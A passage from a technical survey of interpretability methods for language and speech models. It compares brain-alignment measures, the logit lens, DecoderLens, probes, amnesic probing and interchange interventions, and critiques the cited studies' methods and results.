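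The two methods can agree quite well across a varied set of models. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 audio models, several of them speech recognisers, with auditory cortex responses to 165 everyday sounds. Across the trained models, one method's scores accounted for 75% of the variance in the other's in one group of listeners and 79% in a second. Some of the models matched the brain poorly on both measures, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to get.

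Text models that resemble one another are harder to rank. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, found no strong differences among 15 models with regression. They attribute this to the method's flexibility, since they chose the best layer for each model and region and tuned the penalty separately for each split of the data. RSA didn't produce the expected ranking either, and showed no clear benefit from larger models or from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) had reported a benefit from instruction tuning for two model families with regression, RSA and CKA. The use of RSA therefore can't by itself explain why Ryskina and colleagues found no clear benefit from it.

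The choice of measure changed the winner in one of the best-controlled comparisons. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 design with the same tokenizer, five each on children's stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code.

| Brain recordings | Regression | RSA (best layer) |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 243 sentences | Stories 0.122, code average 0.069, untrained 0.064 | Stories 0.139, every code model 0.070 or less, untrained 0.072 |
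| fMRI, 384 sentences | Stories beat the code average in 11 of 12 layers | Machine code 0.096, stories 0.090 |
| Electrodes on the brain, word by word | Stories 0.170, code average 0.170, untrained 0.175 | Machine code 0.29, stories 0.20, untrained 0.13 |

On the 243 sentences, the methods agree that only training on stories brought a model closer to the brain. On the 384 sentences, the machine-code models score highest under RSA, but by a margin too small to mean much. In the last row, regression shows almost no effect of training, while RSA shows a large one that favours models trained on text with hardly any English words.

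Parra found that the machine-code models' activations on the 243 sentences varied along only about three directions. If one direction followed something as simple as a word's position in the sentence, and the brain's responses also changed steadily from word to word, RSA scores would be high without any shared knowledge of language. Parra warns that RSA is sensitive to whatever dominates both sets of distances, but didn't test the word-position explanation.

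Rankings can also change when the measure stays the same but the data are split differently. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues found that models like GPT predict brain activity better than models like BERT. A signed peer review in *Open reviews* (2025) describes a reanalysis of the data by Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues. The original study had assigned scans to training and test sets at random, so neighbouring scans, which are similar, could end up in different sets. When the reanalysis kept neighbouring scans together, GPT's advantage effectively disappeared.

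## Tests against the model's own behaviour

Researchers can judge a model's activations against the model's own output, which is a closer standard than brain recordings because it comes from the model itself. For example, if a probe trained on some layer classifies "cat" as singular, they can check whether the model then predicts "sleeps" instead of "sleep" (output readout), and whether altering the activations changes that prediction (an intervention).

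### The logit lens

Output readout normally starts from the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, extends it to earlier layers. Each Transformer layer adds its results to the residual stream, so the vector halfway up has as many dimensions as the final one. The lens applies the model's own output layer to that vector, as if no layers remained:

$$P_l(k)=\frac{\exp(e_k^\top r_l)}{\sum_j\exp(e_j^\top r_l)}$$

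Here $r_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, usually after normalisation, and $e_k$ is the output layer's vector for token $k$. For the input "The cat near the dogs", the lens shows the layer at which "sleeps" starts to score higher than "sleep".

The lens has the same form as a linear probe, except that its weights come from the model rather than from labelled examples. Comparing "sleeps" with "sleep" means measuring the activation along one fixed direction, $e_{\text{sleeps}}-e_{\text{sleep}}$. If a middle layer encodes the subject's number along another direction, and later layers map it onto this one, a trained probe can detect the number in the middle layer but the lens can't.

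He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, therefore preferred to probe middle layers, which training doesn't directly optimise for predicting words. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of English sentence pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". For each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, they trained classifiers to tell from the last token's activation whether a sentence was grammatical. Classifiers using averaged word vectors without context already did very well on 26 sets, so He and colleagues left these out of their detailed analysis. On the other 41, scores rose through the first third of the layers and then declined slightly. Sets whose sentences had deeper syntax trees for their length needed more layers (a correlation of 0.58). These results show which layers let a classifier detect grammaticality, but not whether the model's predictions depend on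 it.

The lens also works on spoken-dialogue models. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to one while a user is speaking. After the user had said "explain their pros and", the lens already decoded "con" and "cons" from intermediate layers. "Pros and cons" is a set phrase, so this example shows that the model predicts common word sequences more than that it understands the request.

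### DecoderLens

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, needs a different lens. It has an encoder, which processes the audio, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one token at a time. No residual stream runs from one to the other, so the decoder's output matrix can't be applied directly to the encoder's activations. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, instead hand the whole decoder the activations of an earlier encoder layer:

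$$\text{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big)$$

The input is $w$, $\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i$ is the output of encoder layer $i$, and $f$ is the normalisation that normally follows the last encoder layer. The result is a full transcript for every layer. For a recording about "turning off gadgets that are not in use", the 24 encoder layers of Whisper's medium version gave these results:

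| Encoder layer | Transcript |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Nothing |
| 8–14 | Unrelated text, such as "tornado" |
| 15–19 | Correct except for "not news" in place of "not in use" |
| 20 | Correct except for "not used" |
| 21–24 | Correct |

The first seven layers may still contain information about the words. Langedijk and colleagues warn of representational drift, where earlier layers may encode features in a form the decoder can't use. The tuned lens reduces this problem for the logit lens by training a linear correction for each layer, but DecoderLens involves no training.

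*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) shows that a layer can encode information about speech even when a lens decodes almost no words from it. The study applied nearly the same method to a larger version of Whisper with 32 encoder layers. Up to layer 22, the lens produced mostly empty transcripts or punctuation, yet a linear probe on layer 22 identified with 97% accuracy which of four English accents a speaker had. Other probes separated some categories of spoken words, such as fruits and clothing, by layers 18 to 21. The finding holds even though the probes and the lens tested different properties.

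The lens can also make a layer look more informative than it is, because the decoder is a language model and fills gaps with plausible text. One recording began "Yes, I need repose", but the lens decoded layer 26 as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Langedijk and colleagues saw an extreme case in a small Transformer they had trained on logic problems. Its decoder produced variables and truth values in the right format and order even when given random noise.

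*Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) uses the method to transcribe languages that Whisper doesn't officially support, such as Javanese. It takes activations from earlier encoder layers, on the hypothesis that these are less specialised for the supported languages.

### Probes and sentence probabilities

A language model's preference between two sentences provides a direct comparison with a probe. The model assigns each sentence a probability, whose logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

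$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

It passes a BLiMP item if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, compared this test with a very simple probe in 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The probe uses one direction, the difference between two averages:

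$$\theta=\mu_{\text{grammatical}}-\mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

Li and Kim calculated the averages from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, using the last layer's activation at the final punctuation mark. They then tested the probe on BLiMP, where it passed an item if the grammatical sentence lay further along $\theta$ than the ungrammatical one.

Sentence probability did better than the probe in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The gap shrank as models grew, and in larger models the probe did better by up to 6.9 points. Some kinds of error were easier to detect with the probe in nearly every model, and others with probability. Li and Kim call the two measures complementary and suggest that some grammatical information in the activations doesn't reach the output probabilities.

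Another explanation is that the information does affect the model's predictions, but other differences between the sentences outweigh it. Suppose a grammatical error lowers one sentence's log probability by 2, but a rarer word in the correct sentence lowers that sentence's log probability by 3. The model then gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, even though the error affected its predictions. Like a distance, sentence probability adds up every difference between two sentences, while a probe can pick out one. The measures also use different activations. A sentence's probability comes from the predictions made before each token, whereas Li and Kim's probe uses the activation after the last token.

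They did rule out the simplest shortcut, in which the probe just detects improbable sentences, by calculating $\theta$ from unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Some overlap with other properties remained, because 11% of the probes for grammaticality also worked on contrasts such as plausible versus implausible events, compared with 56% that worked across sets of grammatical errors.

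### Probabilities and prompted answers

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared prompted answers with sentence probabilities in 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The study used eight prompts, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and swapped the order of the sentences to cancel any preference for the first or second option.

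Both methods were accurate, but they didn't agree closely about individual items. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.25. If each method were right 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean agreement on 86.5%. Only about a third of one method's errors would then also be errors for the other.

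Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers specifically reveal its own probabilities. If they do, model A's answers should predict A's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model B, such as a copy trained from different random starting weights. Answers and probabilities matched somewhat better between more similar models, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. A simpler task, choosing the likelier next word, gave the same result. Prompted answers therefore seem to draw on related knowledge without reporting the probabilities. Models below 70 billion parameters did better on probability comparisons, and larger ones did better when prompted, so the choice of method can also change how models compare.

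Probes sometimes recover more than prompts do. Glazer and colleagues trained a probe on Whisper's encoder to recognise a speaker's gender, and it reached 94.6% accuracy at layer 25. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that receives audio through the same encoder, was right only 87.8% of the time when asked. But the probe used 2,000 labelled examples and its best layer, while Qwen2-Audio could use only the encoder's final output.

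In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters two tasks, and the gap was much wider in one of them. One task was to find stories with the same underlying plot as a given story. The other was to find phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as those translated as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 if every true match ranks above every false one.

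| Method | Similar plots | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Trained probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompted Llama models | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Prompted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Distance between phrases in the text | – | 0.98 |

The last row weakens the probe's win on parallel phrases. These phrases tend to be close together, and distance alone outperforms every other method. Activations of nearby phrases share much of their context, so the probe and cosine similarity could succeed by detecting closeness. The prompts removed that clue by listing the candidates in random order.

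The tie on plots isn't evidence of equal skill either, because the prompted Llama models ranked a true match above a false one in only 45% to 49% of pairs, where chance is 50%. If the probe's candidate lists had a similar make-up, its score of 0.35 is also close to chance. McGovern and colleagues are still right to warn that, in general, a prompt can fail where another method succeeds. But these results don't show that Llama recognised the rhetoric and couldn't report it.

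### Ambiguous words

The studies so far compare a probe or a similarity score with behaviour. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tests a similarity score, output readout and an intervention on the same kind of material. It uses words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words whose meaning has expanded over time, such as "mouse". Each word appears in two sentences, for example "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse".

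The three models were GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. In every layer, Scott and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations. They also used the logit lens to predict the next token from each activation and measured the difference between the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

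$P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of next-token probabilities. A divergence of zero means that they are identical.

Scott and colleagues used activation patching for the intervention. They ran the model on sentence A and saved one layer's activation at the target position. They then ran it on sentence B, replaced B's activation at that layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run. If the activation determines the prediction, the model should make A's predictions while processing B. They scored this by how many of the ten most probable tokens matched A's. The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings, with activations patched from A into B.

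| Model | Cosine distance in early, middle and late layers | Matching tokens after a swap in early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones. The predictions, however, differed most in the late layers. In GPT-2, their average KL divergence rose with depth from 2.1 to 10.7 and then 16.5. Swapping late activations nearly always swapped the predictions too, so the late layers still distinguished the two senses. The pattern was the same for words with related meanings.

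Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers encode the distinction in a form that cosine distance detects poorly. They suggest this explains a 2024 result by Capone and colleagues, who asked models to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings moderately matched people's judgements but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own activations.

Predictions can diverge while cosine distance stays the same, because cosine distance ignores the length of a vector and the output layer doesn't. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, and that the model's raw scores for them are $(s,0)$ in one sentence and $(0,s)$ in the other. The cosine distance between these score vectors is 1 whatever the value of $s$, but the KL divergence between the resulting predictions is 0.46 if $s$ is 1 and 10.0 if $s$ is 10. A model that only became more confident in its late layers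 would therefore show diverging predictions without any change in angle. Scott and colleagues didn't test how much of their result this explains.

The swaps are weaker evidence than the 95% figure suggests. The output layer uses only the last layer's activation at the current position, so replacing that activation has to replace the prediction, and a high score in the late layers is close to guaranteed. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative because they mostly succeed even though later layers can still draw on the surrounding words.

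Some of the sentence pairs also can't test what the study set out to test. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are identical up to and including "pen". Because these models read from left to right, their activations at "pen" are the same in both sentences. The study's example of a swap, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has the same problem at "bank". Any effect of swapping activations in such pairs must come from a later position.

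It is also uncertain whether the distances reflect meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances were much smaller, with a median of 0.19 in Llama's late layers. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, unlike the sentences for the two senses of "bank". Two differently worded sentences about river banks would have been a better control.

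In a further experiment, Scott and colleagues set one layer's activations to zero and measured the effect on later layers. In Llama, this reduced the distance between senses by only 4% to 14% on average, but reduced the difference in predictions by 95% to 100%. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer destroyed both. Distance therefore predicted the effect on Llama's behaviour very poorly, though nobody knows why Llama differs.

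Scott and colleagues didn't train a probe. Apart from normalisation, the output layer is linear, so some linear readout must separate any two final activations that lead to different predictions. However, a single probe might still fail to recognise the financial sense of "bank" in new sentences.

### Amnesic probing

Swapping an activation transfers everything it encodes. To test a single property, researchers can remove it and see whether the model's predictions suffer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as amnesic probing and applied it to BERT. The procedure has four steps:

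1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from one layer's activations.
2. Remove the direction $w$ that the classifier uses from every activation: $h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.
4. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the model and measure how much its word predictions worsen.

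The projection doesn't need the correct label of each item it alters, unlike the residualisation that Huo and Dunbar used on speech. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property was not a good guide to how much removing that property affected the model's behaviour.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a similar contrast in newer models, using CKA, probes and removal. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but don't use it.

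The probe's score is too low to firmly support that conclusion. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the removed directions may have contained little information. The probe may also have detected how hard a problem was, which a model does not need in order to solve it.

Their CKA results give a clearer reason to be cautious about similarity scores. Pairs of models had a higher average CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906), so models may process a question similarly and still answer it differently. CKA also fell from 0.875 in the layers before a probe could detect correctness to 0.274 in the layers after that point.

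### Does removal damage other properties?

Removing one property can damage others, and that damage may be why the model then fails. In the vowel and loudness example from the previous section, a perfect vowel classifier subtracts the second unit, which encodes only loudness, from the first, which encodes both vowel and loudness.

| Vowel | Loudness | Original activation | After removing the classifier's direction | After removing the difference in averages |
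|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +3 | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 3) |
| −1 | +3 | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) |
| +1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −3) |
| −1 | −3 | (−4, −3) | (−3.5, −3.5) | (0, −3) |

Removing the classifier's direction shifts the loudness values by half a unit, in a way that depends on the vowel. A second classifier can use this shift to get three of the four items right with a threshold at 3. Amnesic probing would therefore remove the remaining direction too, leaving every item at (0, 0) and deleting all loudness information. If the model then performed worse, a researcher might attribute the drop to the missing vowel information, even though the loudness information is also gone.

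Elazar and colleagues answered this objection with two controls. They removed the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage came from losing dimensions in general. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its later layers, to see whether its performance recovered. The first control can't rule out damage to a particular related property, such as loudness here. The second is more specific, but retraining may teach the model to work around other damage.

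Choosing a better direction also helps. The last column shows the result of removing the direction given by the difference between the average activations for the two vowels, which deletes the vowel in one step and leaves loudness intact. This works here because the two properties are independent. If the loud recordings mostly contained one vowel, the difference in averages would partly reflect loudness, and removing it would damage both properties.

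Finding no effect is also ambiguous. Linear removal can miss information encoded nonlinearly, such as the quadratic encoding of subject–verb agreement described earlier, and the model's later nonlinear layers might still use it. The model may also have a second copy of the information elsewhere, such as in its representation of another word.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces a property instead of deleting it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used such interventions to compare methods of finding grammatical properties. One of their 29 tasks tests agreement between subject and verb:

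1. Run the model on a base input, "The author near the senators", after which it should predict "is".
2. Run it on a source input, "The authors near the senators", after which it should predict "are".
3. Choose a layer, a position in the sentence and a direction that supposedly encodes number.
4. In the base run, replace the activation's value along that direction with the value from the source run, leaving everything else unchanged.
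5. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether "are" has become more probable.

With a direction $a$ of length 1, the altered activation is

$$h^*=h_{\text{base}}+\big(a^\top h_{\text{source}}-a^\top h_{\text{base}}\big)\,a$$

The effect is a log odds ratio:

$$\log\left(\frac{P(\text{is})}{P(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{P^*(\text{are})}{P^*(\text{is})}\right)$$

where $P$ is the original probability and $P^*$ the probability after the intervention. If "is" falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and "are" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is $\log 24$, or 3.2. A score of zero means no effect.

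The model produced the new value along $a$, so the activation should stay closer to normal than after a deletion. The combination of that value with the rest of the activation can still be unusual. If the chosen direction also encodes part of another property, the intervention changes that property too.

Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method had 400 training examples per task and faced 100 new ones in the test. For every layer, they kept the position in the sentence with the largest average effect, and then averaged over layers. These are the results for the largest model:

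| How the method chooses the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS), trained to change the output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters found without labels | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Direction of greatest variance (PCA) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
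| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, as expected, because it is trained to maximise the change that the test measures. It can also make a model follow arbitrary rules. Selectivity corrects for this with a version of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which test how well each method can impose an arbitrary mapping between inputs and outputs. After this correction, the linear probe ranked first in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

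This is some of the best evidence that probes can find directions a language model uses. An effect of 3.42 means that changing the model's activity along the probe's single direction typically multiplied the odds in favour of the other verb by about 31. The two methods that use variance or distances instead of labels found directions with about half that effect on the logarithmic scale. The test was unusually favourable to them because the sentences came from templates and varied little in other ways. In natural text, the direction of greatest variance would probably have less to do with grammar.

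LDA shows that a method built to separate categories needn't find a direction that changes the output. It divides the difference between the category averages by the covariance of the activations, which favours directions with little variance, so swapping values along them barely changes the activation. LDA also has to estimate the whole covariance matrix, and 400 examples are few for that.

Arora and colleagues also used DAS to study how a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters learned two difficult constructions during training. One was the use of words like "any" and "ever", which usually require a negative context. The other links a question word to a gap later in the sentence, as in "what the waiters found". They found that the model learned the mechanisms for both in distinct stages early in training rather than gradually.

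### Assimilated sounds in speech recognition

Speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the lips are already closing for the /p/, but listeners still hear "clean". In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) combined behavioural tests, probes and interventions to find out how a speech recogniser handles such cases. They studied the base version of wav2vec 2.0, further trained on 960 hours of transcribed English audiobooks.

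The first test measured how often the model wrote the intended word. It wrote "clean" more often for "cleam pan" than for "cleam spoon", where the following /s/ gives no reason for an /m/. But it still corrected 40% of cases like "cleam spoon", so it probably also relied on the fact that "cleam" isn't a word. It corrected much less often when the changed sound produced a real word, as in "a quick rum picks you up" for "a quick run picks you up". An earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity made no difference to the model, although it does affect human listeners.

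Pouw and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish /n/ from /m/ in ordinary recordings, and applied them to the changed consonants. When the model wrote "cleam", the probes favoured /m/ in every layer. When it wrote "clean", they favoured /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the last ones. The match between probes and transcript in the last layers is partly guaranteed, because the model produces the written letter from the same activation. The earlier preference for /m/ is more informative, because it shows that the model first encodes the sound as spoken and corrects it later. A copy of the model that wasn't trained on transcripts showed a similar shift, except in the final layers.

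The probes show where the correction appears but not what causes it. To find the cause, Pouw and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs such as "thim packet", which the model transcribed as "thin packet", and "thim leaflet", which it transcribed unchanged. They swapped activations in individual attention heads and feedforward blocks to trace which parts of the context changed the written consonant. The results suggest that the model needs only minimal cues from the neighbouring sounds to make the correction.

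Context can also mislead a recogniser. Glazer and colleagues created 700 sentences in which the speaker says an unexpected word, such as "white lice" instead of the more likely "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word 153 times. They then replaced the activations of individual components with ones recorded from white noise. Replacements in the encoder corrected 85% of these errors, and replacements in the decoder corrected 82%.

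The paper concludes that expectations about words already arise in the encoder, which researchers often assume to process only sound. The result supports this, but the exact percentages are hard to interpret. An error seems to count as a success if replacing any one of many components restored the word, so some successes could be due to chance. Testing how often the same replacements spoil correct transcripts would show how large that share is.
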